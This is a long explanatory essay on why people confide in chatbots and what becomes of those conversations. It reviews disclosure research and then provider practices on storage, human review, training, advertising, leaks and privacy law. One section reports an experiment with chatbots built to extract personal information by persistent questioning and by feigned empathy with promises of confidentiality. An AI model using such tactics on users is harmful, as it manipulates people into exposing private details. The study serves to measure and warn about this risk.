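Nobody in this research talked to a visible human interviewer, although it is often taken to show that people open up more to machines than to people. Everyone talked to the same animated figure, but some believed a stranger was watching. One participant complained afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The machine's advantage therefore came from having no audience, and it might shrink for anyone who pictures a company employee reading the chat.

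In 2017, Lucas and colleagues tested whether anonymity was enough by itself to get people to confide. American service members have reason to hide symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, because their answers to the official post-deployment questionnaire go into their military health records and may affect later jobs and security clearances. The study included 24 National Guard members, just back from a year in Afghanistan, who answered questions about three core symptoms in three ways. On average, they reported 0.25 symptoms on the official form, 0.33 on an anonymous computer form and 0.79 to a virtual interviewer. They were promised similar confidentiality for the anonymous form and the interview, so something about the conversation itself, such as the interviewer's sympathetic remarks, may have helped.

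The difference could also have arisen because the interviewer's questions were more open-ended, or because the interview always came after the anonymous form, so participants had already had time to think about their symptoms. Lucas and colleagues repeated the comparison with 126 service members and veterans, using the same wording in both formats. This time, participants reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The gap was clear only among people whose symptoms looked mild on a separate questionnaire, who reported an average of 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form. Some of them may have been playing down their symptoms on paper, as one would expect if stigma made people reluctant to disclose them.

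### A supposed chatbot against a supposed person

If people open up to machines because machines don't judge them, they should disclose more to a partner they merely believe is a machine. Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner tested this in 2018 in an online chat experiment with 98 people, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*. Some participants talked about a concern and how they felt about it, and others about their schedule for the day. They all chatted with a person, but the researchers told some of them that their partner was a chatbot.

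In Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, Ho reports that participants disclosed just as much to the supposed chatbot as to the supposed person. Those who talked about their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood than those who talked about their schedules, and the benefit was the same whether they thought their partner was a chatbot or a person. Ho attributes this to people instinctively responding to a computer as they would to a person, an idea researchers call "computers are social actors".

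These results count against the idea that machines have a special advantage. People didn't confide more when their partner was, or seemed to be, a machine, nor did they find the conversation less helpful. However, with only 98 people in four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The human partner was also a stranger in an online chat, who was unlikely to tell a participant's friends or bring the matter up later, so Ho and colleagues had removed many of the social consequences that make it hard to confide in a sister or a boss.

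Equal disclosure could also result from two effects that cancel out, if a machine lowers one barrier to confiding but raises another. *Digital Confessions* (2024), an experiment with 286 people, found signs of this. Participants said they disclosed equally intimate information to a chatbot and to a human, but they feared judgement less from the chatbot and trusted the human more. Of the factors measured, only perceived anonymity was directly linked to how intimate the disclosures were.

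Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis also suggests that people disclose roughly as much to machines as to other people. They pooled 146 studies, published between 2003 and 2024, of how people responded to artificial and human partners that performed equally well. Only some of the studies measured self-disclosure, and in those it did not differ significantly on average. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, so Zhou and colleagues also used a Bayesian analysis, which can measure the evidence for "no difference" directly, and found strong support for it. People did find the artificial partners less likeable, less competent and less socially present, which makes the equal disclosure more surprising.

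The partners in these studies included robots, virtual humans and programs with hidden human operators, so the average is weak evidence about any particular modern chatbot. There may also be differences between topics that the average doesn't show. The disclosure results varied too little for Zhou and colleagues to test what might explain the variation. Such low variation is evidence against machines having a large advantage on some topics, unless the studies seldom asked about anything shameful.

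### Experiments with language models

In some recent experiments, people opened up more when they thought they were dealing with a person. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 students in Germany exchange written answers to a series of questions with a partner. The partner's answers were prepared in advance, some by other students and some by PaLM 2, a Google language model now several generations old.

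In a study by Kleinert and colleagues, participants who believed that their partner was human felt closer to the partner after personal questions if a language model had written the partner's answers (4.5 against 3.9 on a nine-point scale). They also revealed slightly more, apparently because the model's answers were more revealing. But when the researchers told participants that they were dealing with an AI, closeness fell from 4.2 to 3.7, regardless of who had written the answers, and participants wrote shorter replies. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports another experiment in which describing the chatbot as human increased disclosure, although one of the researchers said that the effects "aren't dramatic in magnitude".

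These results seem to contradict the virtual interviewer research, but the participants faced different risks in opening up. Kleinert and colleagues excluded students with mental health problems and anyone in psychotherapy. They asked questions meant to help strangers become friends, whereas the virtual interviewer asked about symptoms. People may make less effort with a machine but also fear it less, which could explain both results. The reduced fear may outweigh the lack of effort only when people have a lot to be ashamed of. Nobody has yet tested this directly by varying both the label and how shameful the topic is.

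Most of this evidence comes from single conversations, which can't show whether a machine stays easy to talk to. *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025) followed 26 university students through two weeks of exercises for noticing and changing unhelpful thoughts. Fourteen did them with a small crocheted robot that spoke and moved its head, and 12 with a text chatbot. GPT-3.5 wrote the messages for both. Trained annotators marked which of the students' replies revealed intimate opinions, judgements or emotions. The share of such replies rose from 27% on the first day to 42% on the last with the robot, but fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot.

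Both groups were talking to a machine, so the absence of a human judge can't explain why they diverged. The robot's physical presence may have held the students' attention for longer. With groups this small, and only the first and last days compared, a few talkative or bored students could also have caused much of the difference.

The decline with the chatbot fits earlier evidence, however. Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis (2021) had people chat repeatedly with Mitsuku, an older social chatbot, for three weeks. People disclosed less as the novelty wore off. Mitsuku was much less capable than today's chatbots, so they may have tired of it for reasons that no longer apply. Even so, people may disclose a lot in a first conversation partly out of curiosity.

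In Vecchione and colleagues' study, disclosure deepened instead. Most participants started with work, school assignments or planning, and moved on to their relationships and distress so gradually that many didn't notice. One realised it only on wondering, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Unlike the students, these people had chosen to keep using a chatbot. The study recruited only people who already used one for support, so it would have missed anyone who had tried confiding in a chatbot and lost interest. The two patterns are therefore compatible, because disclosure may fade among people whom a researcher assigns to a chatbot and deepen among those who return because they need it.

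### For whom, and about what

The case that machines have a real advantage is strongest when people have something to hide from other people. The computer questionnaires made the most difference for illegal or stigmatised matters, and the virtual interviewer made the most difference for service members with mild symptoms. The experiments show no consistent advantage for ordinary conversation between strangers. *Self-disclosure themes and semantics*, an analysis of three experiments, found that people talked about much the same themes to human and artificial listeners.

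People may also confide in a chatbot because they lack access to care, which doesn't imply that they like machines better. Some of Vecchione and colleagues' participants had lost their therapist or moved away from their friends, and immigrants had to navigate an unfamiliar insurance system. A remote worker with few outside contacts called Claude a "pseudo friend". Another participant said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't." For most participants, the chatbot filled gaps in their other support rather than replacing it. The study had only 18 volunteers, all of them already users, so it can't show how common each reason is, but it does show that frequent use is poor evidence of preference.

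Lonely people may value whatever makes a chatbot seem human, whereas people who fear judgement may value it because it isn't human. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned some of its 183 participants to chat with Replika for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Those with a stronger desire to connect with others tended to attribute more human qualities to the chatbot.

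Many people still prefer a human partner to an artificial one, particularly when emotions are involved, according to research cited by Kleinert and colleagues. Participants in *Digital Confessions* trusted the human more, even though they feared judgement less from the chatbot. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants said that a chatbot's constant questions "really made me spiral worse", and that a conversation with a human therapist resolved the problem.

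## How does a chatbot's manner lead people to reveal more?

Chatbots differ in manner from one another as well as from people. If Ruth types that she has just learned she has multiple sclerosis, one chatbot might list the available treatments. Another might reply that the news must be frightening and ask whether she has told anyone. She is much more likely to mention her husband after the second reply. Providers decide how their chatbots respond, so they can affect how much people reveal without changing anything about privacy.

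### Chatbots that go first

Researchers were testing whether people reciprocate a machine's disclosures long before language models existed. In *Intimate Exchanges*, Moon (2000) found that people were more likely to reveal intimate information a computer asked for when it first gave some information about itself. The order in which things came up also mattered.

The computer didn't offer much in return. It called itself "this computer" and gave impersonal facts, such as its performance. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon attributed results like these to habit. People have so much practice at being polite and returning favours that they do the same with a computer. Nass and Moon argued that anthropomorphism, or attributing human qualities to the machine, could not explain the results, and that people can treat a computer like a person without thinking it is one.

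Some later chatbots appeared to confide in their users. *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) describes an often-cited three-week experiment with 47 university students in Japan. Each student spent seven to ten minutes a day with a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. It asked all of them about their day and, every other day, asked two sensitive questions on subjects such as abuse or sex. One group did only this, while the other two also made small talk with the chatbot. In one of these two groups, it made only bland, general remarks about itself, while in the other it described "its" feelings and experiences in detail. The students knew it was a machine, but the researchers told them that its stories drew on a human counsellor's background.

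Students who had small talk with the chatbot revealed more about their feelings when answering the sensitive questions, and trusted it more. A student who had no small talk said that using the chatbot was "like answering a survey every day". Students whose chatbot shared the most about itself wrote the longest answers. One of them said that because it had shared its own thoughts, "I felt it was my responsibility to answer its questions seriously".

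This is weaker evidence for reciprocity than it seems, because the first group not only heard nothing about the chatbot's supposed feelings but also had no small talk, and any friendly chat might have made students more open. It is fairer to compare the two groups that had small talk. Students with the more forthcoming chatbot gave longer answers to the sensitive questions, but they didn't reveal significantly more about their feelings. Lee also measured trust after the first and third weeks, and it didn't rise significantly in any group, even though the students kept confiding. With about 16 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest rise, but its results don't support the idea that confiding builds trust.

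Other results on reciprocity are mixed. In *Self-Disclosing Chatbot*, Park, Park and Seo report that students named their sources of stress more concretely to a chatbot that first shared its own worries than to an otherwise identical one that didn't. But *You Go First* tested with 86 people whether such disclosures help people form a friendship with a chatbot, and its preliminary results showed no significant difference. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) offers a possible reason for the inconsistency. It concludes from earlier research that a chatbot's disclosures help only if they seem relevant and appropriate, and notes that most experiments used generic ones.

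### Asking, helping and sympathising

A language model can fit its reply to what the user has just said, which these scripted chatbots mostly couldn't do. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested how much information such chatbots could get out of people when designed to do so. They randomly assigned 502 people to twelve chatbots, which combined four ways of behaving with three language models. Participants chatted about whatever they liked and then answered questions about the experience. The researchers explained the study's purpose only at the end.

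The ordinary chatbot simply chatted. The direct version openly asked for personal information throughout the conversation. The useful-answer version dealt with the user's request first and then asked. The empathic version did the same, and also sympathised, validated the user's feelings, told short stories about other people's similar experiences and promised confidentiality. Zhan and colleagues counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation. For some participants, they also compared the answers with what the same people had told the recruitment website, and found 40 cases of false details.

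| Version | Personal information obtained | Confirmed cases of false details | Trust in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Very little | 3 | No different from the empathic version |
| Empathic | Much more than the ordinary version | 4 | No different from the ordinary version |
| Useful answer, then a question | The most, level with the direct version | 17 | Lower than for the ordinary version |
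| Direct | The most, level with the useful-answer version | 16 | Lower than for the ordinary and empathic versions |

The two versions that obtained the most personal information also annoyed some participants, who expressed discomfort with the questions in about 34% of conversations with the direct version and 19% of those with the useful-answer version. One said, "I felt like I was being interrogated". Another, who wanted advice about changing jobs, had expected questions about skills but was asked, "What is your name and your age?" Some gave a false name and admitted it. Nobody reported discomfort with the empathic version, whose questions tended to follow from what the person had just said.

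In this study, both of the blunter versions of the chatbot obtained significantly more information than the empathic one. The abstract and King's College London's press release, *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025), call empathic strategies the most effective, which could lead many people to believe that empathy extracts the most information. The empathic version was the most effective only in the sense that it got a good deal of mostly truthful information without making people suspicious. The release also says that malicious chatbots can get people to reveal up to 12.5 times more personal information, but that figure probably comes from one of the blunter versions.

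The large gap between the empathic and ordinary versions is also weaker evidence for the effect of empathy than it appears. In about 85% of its conversations, the ordinary chatbot rarely asked for personal information, so people had little reason to give any. The direct version is a better comparison because it asked about as often as the empathic one but had no instructions to sympathise. It obtained more, so asking explains much of the gap. Differences between the language models also support this explanation. The Mistral model tended to stop asking after the first few exchanges and obtained the least, while the largest model often asked several questions at once and obtained the most.

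Sympathy seems to have changed how people felt about the questions and whether they answered honestly. This is uncertain because the empathic version did several things at once, and its promise of confidentiality might have reassured people more than its kind words did. People may also have trusted all twelve chatbots more than they would have outside a university study.

The count of personal details measures breadth much better than depth. An age and an illness each count as one detail, and people most often gave their age, hobbies and country. A person who spent twenty minutes describing a single trauma could score lower than one who gave their job, city and nationality. The experiment therefore can't show whether sympathy leads people to say more about what troubles them most.

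People can reveal more in conversation with a chatbot than on a form. Zhan and colleagues offered a separate group of 50 people an optional form, promising a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Only 24% filled in any of it, whereas more than 90% of those who used the most successful useful-answer and empathic chatbots revealed something. All three people who completed the whole form lied. People wrote things like "I like country music" on the form, but a participant who asked a chatbot for honeymoon advice ended up explaining that their mother opposed the marriage. The chatbot had followed up by asking how the couple met, which isn't possible with a form.

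### Feeling understood without feeling cared for

Interviews are better suited to finding out what sympathy means to people who confide in a chatbot. When Cao and colleagues asked their 21 interviewees to define empathy, the answers fell into five components:

- Understanding means grasping someone's thoughts, situation or emotions.
- Resonating means feeling what the other person feels.
- Caring means being truly concerned about them.
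- Expressing means showing support through words and tone.
- Helping means doing something to improve their situation, which can include disagreeing with them.

Most interviewees thought chatbots could not resonate with their feelings or care about them, but could understand, express support and help. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic. One woman had talked to a chatbot at length about her father's death. It brought up things she had told it before and said they explained why she was feeling as she did. A man said a chatbot had identified reasons for his feelings that he hadn't mentioned, which "made me feel seen and understood". He said he would be more willing to open up and might even share things that had happened to him in the past.

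For some people, the chatbot's lack of real feeling was an advantage. One man said he could share more with ChatGPT because he knew it had no genuine empathy, so he wouldn't be embarrassed. This fits the earlier evidence that people are less afraid of being judged by a machine. The woman who had lost her father, however, was attracted by the "human" element, and would talk less about her trauma if the chatbot came across as too robotic.

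Most of Cao and colleagues' interviewees disclosed more while insisting that the chatbot felt nothing for them. This complicates a popular theory, which *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) states clearly, that people disclose more because a chatbot seems human. According to this theory, polite, validating language leads users to see a chatbot as a supportive confidant instead of a system that processes data. They come to feel a one-sided closeness to it, sense less risk, and share more.

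There are at least two explanations for this. One is that people give a chatbot more context because they get better answers in return, as the privacy calculus would predict. Cao and colleagues lean towards this explanation, and some interviewees rated a chatbot's advice above an ordinary friend's. The other is Nass and Moon's theory that people respond socially out of habit. Someone can sincerely say that a chatbot doesn't care and still react to its kind words as they would to a friend's. The earlier interviewee's view that people drop their guard without noticing would support this explanation. Interviews can't show which explanation is right, because people can't report influences they don't notice.

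A chatbot's manner can affect what people tell it even if they don't believe that it is human or that it cares. This matters for policy because, as Cao and colleagues note, recent legislation requires AI companions to remind users that they aren't talking to a human. Such reminders may correct a false belief, but most of these interviewees didn't hold that belief.

We can't tell from this study how common any of this is, because Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already perceived empathy from a chatbot, and all 21 had used one for therapy or companionship. The interviewees also judged for themselves that they shared more, and there is no record of what they would have told a colder chatbot. Seeming human probably still has some effect, since people in the experiments by Kleinert and colleagues described earlier wrote shorter replies when they knew their partner was an AI.

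### Human-like cues, voice and memory

A chatbot can seem more human in ways that have little to do with sympathy. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) tested some of these with a robot. One version only held the conversation. Another also gave small signals that it was listening, such as a nod or "mm-hm", and a third added active listening, which means responding to what the speaker has said. Participants noticed differences in how well the robot seemed to listen, but the amount of information, thoughts and feelings they disclosed didn't differ significantly between the groups. A second analysis found that disclosure of information and feelings tended to rise from the plainest robot to the most attentive one, but these trends were barely significant (p = 0.049 and 0.046, where 0.05 is the usual cut-off). If such cues increase disclosure, the effect is probably modest.

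Speaking aloud may make people less careful. A few of Cao and colleagues' interviewees used only text for this reason, though they merely suspected that speaking had this effect on them. Kian and colleagues' trial of a talking robot doesn't show whether voice matters, since students may have opened up because of the robot's physical presence instead.

The evidence on memory is better. Many chatbots can now draw on earlier conversations, and people may be more open with one that seems to know them. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested this at Google DeepMind, which develops such systems. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing their relationships with a chatbot. The chatbot had a summary of all of each person's earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand in the second, and no personal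 information in the third.

Memory made no difference to how close people felt to the chatbot or how intimate they thought their conversations had been. It may have slightly increased how much they disclosed, though participants may not have noticed. In the conversation logs, the number of personal disclosures rose from day to day in every group, but faster in the group with memory. By the last day, the faster rise had added roughly 0.4 disclosures per conversation. Over the whole week, this group averaged 3.34 disclosures per conversation, compared with 3.04 in the group without personal information, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Akbulut and colleagues hadn't planned the analysis of the logs in advance, so the analysis needs repeating.

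Returning daily seems to have mattered more than the chatbot's memory. Over the week, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and described their conversations as increasingly intimate. By the end, they also found it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI. Some of the increase in disclosure may have come from the set topics, which changed daily and included boundaries and strained relationships. Still, people can become more open with a chatbot that remembers nothing about them.

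*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) suggests how a chatbot's memory could lead users to disclose more over time. The chatbot mentions something it has stored, such as the user's job, and the user confirms or corrects it. A summary of the conversation then records the user's reaction, which the chatbot can bring up next time. To test this, the researchers took single replies, removed only the remembered details and generated the user's next message again. Most of the effect on that message disappeared. Mentioning a fact may therefore matter more than storing it. However, these users were simulated, and real people might find the reminders tiresome or alarming.

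### When sympathy helps and when it backfires

Some people find a chatbot's reminders unwelcome. One of Cao and colleagues' interviewees wanted empathy when he asked a chatbot how to cope with his father's death, but he didn't want that sympathy carried over when he later returned to the same chat for a quick answer. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of companion chatbots, argues that telling a chatbot something once doesn't give it permission to bring it up again. Its interviewees wanted chatbots to leave closed topics alone and to accept corrections. People expect the same tact from friends, who can usually tell when someone doesn't want to talk about a death.

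Sympathy can also seem false. A few of Zhan and colleagues' participants called the empathic chatbot's stories about other people's experiences "inauthentic" or "unnecessary". One participant answered a personal question with "You don't need it. You're just an AI". Nobody complained about the supportive tone itself, which suggests that people object less to kind words than to a machine that acts as if it had personal experience to draw on. If so, the chatbots that most closely imitate human reciprocity may be the most likely to put people off.

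Kind words can be unwelcome when they replace help. Cao and colleagues interviewed a man who became irritated when a chatbot made a mistake. The chatbot acknowledged his frustration but didn't fix the problem, which he found "manipulative". Another interviewee had a similar experience and said it made her less open. Most interviewees didn't want much empathy when they were looking up facts or working.

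A cold reply can be worse for someone in distress. The man who had asked about coping with his father's death said a chatbot without empathy would probably have been more upsetting to use. Others said they sometimes just needed somewhere to vent. But some of Lee's students valued the chatbot that offered no small talk and little sympathy, because its questions made them think about their lives. One said that looking back on hard times had shown her how much stronger she had become.

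People can get these benefits without revealing everything a chatbot might ask about. A chatbot would need details about Ruth's husband and the loan to advise her about her marriage, but it can acknowledge that she is frightened without them. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend that when people only want someone to listen, a chatbot respond to what they have already said without probing for more. If it can't tell whether they want advice or a listener, it should ask them that instead.

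## Who can read the conversation afterwards?

Suppose Ruth tells a chatbot, "I've just found out I have multiple sclerosis, and my husband doesn't know." The company that provides the chatbot may keep her message for weeks or years. During that time, software may scan it, a contractor may read it, and the company may use it to train a model or choose an advertisement. A court may also order Ruth or the company to hand it over.

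*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares how the providers of five consumer chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) handle such messages. Christakis, a law professor, worked from policies, help pages and settings screens as they stood in February 2026. These show what the companies allow themselves to do, but not how often they do it. The rules also change quickly. Anthropic, for example, did not train Claude on ordinary consumer chats until September 2025, and now does so unless the user opts out.

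### Storage and memory

Ruth's message normally stays in her chat history until she deletes it. Most of these chatbots offer a temporary or private mode, which keeps a conversation out of the history and training. The provider still stores it for a while to run the service and catch abuse. OpenAI deletes temporary chats within 30 days, and Google keeps Gemini conversations for up to 72 hours even when the user has turned off saving.

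A chatbot with memory may create a second record, a short note about the user that it can use in later conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* examined how much health information ends up in such notes. The researchers collected 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model found personal health information in 21% of the conversations and rated how risky it was. About 3.6% fell into the two highest risk levels, which cover stigmatised conditions, patient numbers and the names of hospitals or doctors. Two of the researchers checked 200 cases by hand and agreed with the model in 94% of them.

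The histories also contained 7,051 notes that ChatGPT had saved about 766 of these people. In more than 95% of cases, the user's message contained no request to remember anything. One note recorded that a user was taking medication for opioid addiction, and another that someone had a persistent cough and a slight fever in the evenings. (The researchers changed identifying details in these examples.) A note about a cough can stay on file long after the cough has passed.

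The study's figures don't support its conclusion that memory disproportionately retains the riskiest health facts. The share of notes in the top two risk levels was also 3.6%, and stigmatised conditions made up a smaller part of the health information in notes (4.7%) than in conversations (8.1%). The researchers also report that 41% of the notes contained health information, yet the model rated 82% of all notes as carrying no health risk. Notes about age, sex or occupation made up 62% of the supposed health disclosures, which probably explains much of this discrepancy.

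The finding that people seldom asked for these notes is stronger, although the researchers searched for phrases such as "remember this" and may have missed requests worded differently. Their data come from an older version of ChatGPT's memory. By September 2026, OpenAI had replaced it by default with a summary that doesn't show users the separate entries, so Ruth could find it harder to check what ChatGPT has stored about her diagnosis than a year earlier.

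### Safety checks and human readers

Providers scan conversations for signs of abuse or danger. Software usually does this first, and people may then look at what it flags. Opting out of training doesn't stop this. Anthropic, for instance, can still use flagged conversations to improve its safety systems after a user has opted out, and it can keep the scores its software assigns to them for seven years.

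All five providers in Christakis's study reserve the right to let people read conversations. Only Google warned users about this in the chatbot's interface, telling them not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Google can keep a reviewed Gemini chat for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

Companies also have people read conversations to improve their chatbots' answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts and sometimes whole conversations. The contractors rate and criticise the replies, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and to stop it presenting itself as human. A contractor may therefore read Ruth's account of her marriage to help make the chatbot less likely to flatter her. Someone who worked with the prompts doubted that users would "imagine some contractor somewhere"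 was analysing their conversations.

The contractors don't see usernames, but *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) says they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information, but admits that the filter can make mistakes and miss uncommon identifiers. It would catch Ruth's surname more easily than the combination of a new diagnosis, a silent marriage and a loan to her husband's brother.

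Anthropic told Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that it also uses human review for users who switch on the relevant setting, and that it removes account identifiers first. "Switch on" could mislead people, because in February 2026 the setting that allowed Anthropic to train on consumer chats was on by default, so some users will have agreed by not changing it.

Later in September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. 404 Media had earlier asked OpenAI where it told users about human readers. OpenAI did not reply until after the article was published, when it pointed to a help page.

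According to OpenAI's help page on consumer data, authorised staff and contractors may look at content to provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. OpenAI says that it logs all such access and limits it to people who need it. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used". OpenAI can therefore argue that it told users that people may read their conversations, but many users will never have seen the page.

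OpenAI has used a similar defence in another privacy suit, about the alleged disclosure of a woman's prompts. The company argued that she consented by accepting the privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). A court may accept that as legal consent, but accepting a policy is weak evidence that users know who reads their chats, since more than half of the people in the mental health interviews described earlier never read privacy policies.

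### Use in training

A provider can also use Ruth's conversation to train a later model. Christakis found that providers' rules on this differed most in what a user loses by refusing. The table shows the rules as of February 2026.

| Chatbot | Training on consumer chats | What the user loses by refusing | What users may overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On by default | Nothing; the chat history stays | Rating one answer can release the whole conversation for training |
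| Gemini | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Saved chats | Submitting feedback can also allow Google to use a chat |
| Claude | On by default | Nothing stated | Agreeing extends storage in Anthropic's internal systems from 30 days to as much as five years |
| Grok | On by default | Nothing stated | Rating one answer has the same effect as in ChatGPT |
| DeepSeek | Allowed, but the default is unclear | Unclear | DeepSeek mentions a way to refuse without clearly explaining how to use it |

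If Ruth opts out of training but clicks a thumbs-up because one reply comforted her, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation. Many people use Grok through the social network X, whose terms have, since January 2026, given X a licence to use prompts and answers "for any purpose". Christakis thinks this appears to undercut the opt-out.

Providers normally don't train on conversations from business accounts unless the company agrees, which is why Christakis left such accounts out of his study. But the employer controls these accounts and may be able to export or inspect what its staff type. If Ruth mentioned her diagnosis to a chatbot on her work account, her boss might be able to read it, even if the provider didn't use it for training.

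Many people imagine a chatbot repeating their secret to another user. This can't happen straight away through training, because companies train models in periodic runs, not after each message. It could happen later, because language models can memorise parts of their training material. Christakis cites an early 2026 study in which researchers got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce about 77% of the first *Harry Potter* book.

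Ruth's message would probably be harder for a stranger to retrieve than the book was for the researchers. They could give the model the book's opening and ask it to continue, but a stranger wouldn't know how Ruth's message began. Famous books also appear many times in training material, which makes them easier to memorise, and providers try to remove duplicates and personal details. Christakis found few publicly documented cases of a mainstream chatbot revealing identifiable private chats in this way. For most people, the stored conversation is a more serious risk than the trained model, because anyone who obtains it can read it.

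Chatbots are not a reliable source on company practices that affect these risks, since a language model can invent details about its own provider. Christakis asked all five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished ideas would leak to other users. Each first called the risk very low or negligible, but then added that training could carry ideas into later answers. DeepSeek's chatbot went furthest, advising users to assume that others might read anything they typed.

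### Advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for logged-in American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. The other four providers did not show ads in their chatbots at that time. OpenAI turned ad personalisation on by default. If memory was also on, the company could use past chats and stored memories to choose someone's ads. When it announced the test, OpenAI said it would not show ads near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics.

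OpenAI says that it doesn't sell users' data or share their ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. But a conversation can still influence which ads a user sees, because advertisers can pay to reach a certain kind of person and OpenAI decides who fits. PPC Land (2026) reported that an April update to OpenAI's US privacy policy stated for the first time that the company receives purchase data from advertisers. The same update allowed OpenAI to share some user information with marketing partners for ads elsewhere. OpenAI's latest policies, the *US privacy policy* (September 2026) and the *Europe privacy policy* (August 2026), both cover the use of data from advertisers.

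For someone like Ruth, the most likely harm from this is that someone close to her draws an unwelcome inference. An ad for mobility aids might appear on the tablet she shares with her husband, and he might wonder why. OpenAI's promise to keep ads away from conversations about health reduces that risk, but how much depends on how well the software recognises those conversations.

### Leaks and accidental publication

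Some users publish a conversation without realising how widely it can be read. In July 2025, the magazine Fast Company found about 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some of them about mental health and relationships. The users had created a link to share the chat and ticked a box to make it discoverable. OpenAI soon removed the option, saying that it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. By then, a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared conversations. In August, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. The users had pressed a share button without being warned that the page would become searchable.

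Chats can also leak without the user doing anything. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included chat histories. A year later, a researcher gained access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI because the app's maker had misconfigured its database. The app lets people use other companies' models, so its users have to trust its maker as well as the company behind the model.

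Large providers make mistakes too. In July 2024, an engineer discovered that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations on the user's computer as unencrypted text (Morris, 2024, *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*). An intruder would still have needed access to that computer to read them. In late 2025, website owners began finding what looked like ChatGPT prompts in a Google tool that shows which searches lead people to a site. *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet* describes prompts of more than 300 characters in which people asked for help with relationship or business problems. Two investigators concluded that OpenAI had been sending users' prompts to Google as searches. OpenAI said it had fixed a fault affecting a small number of queries.

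These cases show that a company can expose conversations without intending to, which no promise about selling data or training on it would prevent. The numbers can't be used to rank the cases by severity, because some count messages and others count conversations or log entries. They also don't measure the odds that a particular person's chat will leak.

### What privacy law covers

Ruth's neurologist has a professional duty to keep her diagnosis confidential, but a chatbot provider usually doesn't, and HIPAA rarely covers such companies. The same sentence about multiple sclerosis can therefore be much less protected in a chat log than in a clinic's files.

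American law still provides some protection. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises. In 2023 it required BetterHelp, the online therapy company, to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that falls outside HIPAA, and generally requires companies to get consent before collecting more of it than they need to provide what the customer asked for.

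Under European law, protection depends first on the kind of information. The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, puts facts about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion, political opinions and some other subjects in a special category. A company may not process them unless an exception applies, and the most familiar exception is the person's explicit consent. The EU's highest court has held that the rule can cover information that reveals such a fact indirectly. It could therefore cover Ruth's questions about medication if they made her disease obvious, even if she never named it.

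This is awkward for a general-purpose chatbot, because its provider can't know in advance whether the next message will contain a recipe or a diagnosis. Ruth also can't consent on her husband's behalf. Warning people not to enter sensitive information doesn't solve the problem. Christakis notes that Europe's data protection authorities have called such warnings an incomplete response that risks shifting responsibility onto users.

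The GDPR also gives people the right to see their data and, in many circumstances, to have it erased. It forbids companies from keeping data longer than they need it. Christakis argues that storing chats for a very long time is therefore a legal risk, whether or not the company trains on them.

Europeans also have a right to know who receives their data. In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that an organisation must tell people about the recipients when it collects the data, even if those recipients could not identify anyone. Constantin concludes that OpenAI had to tell its European users about human reviewers, even if a contractor in North America could never work out who wrote a prompt. The case was about an EU banking agency, so a court would still have to apply the rule to chatbots, but the reasoning weakens any defence based on hiding usernames.

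### Lawyers, therapists and *United States v. Heppner*

Confidentiality limits whom a professional may tell. Privilege is stronger and lets people keep certain communications out of court. American courts have long recognised it for conversations with lawyers. In 1996 the Supreme Court recognised it for psychotherapists in federal cases, and most states have some version for doctors. Courts accept losing some evidence because a lawyer can't defend someone who hides the damaging facts, and a patient won't speak freely to a therapist who might have to testify. Privilege doesn't apply when, for example, someone uses a lawyer to help commit a crime.

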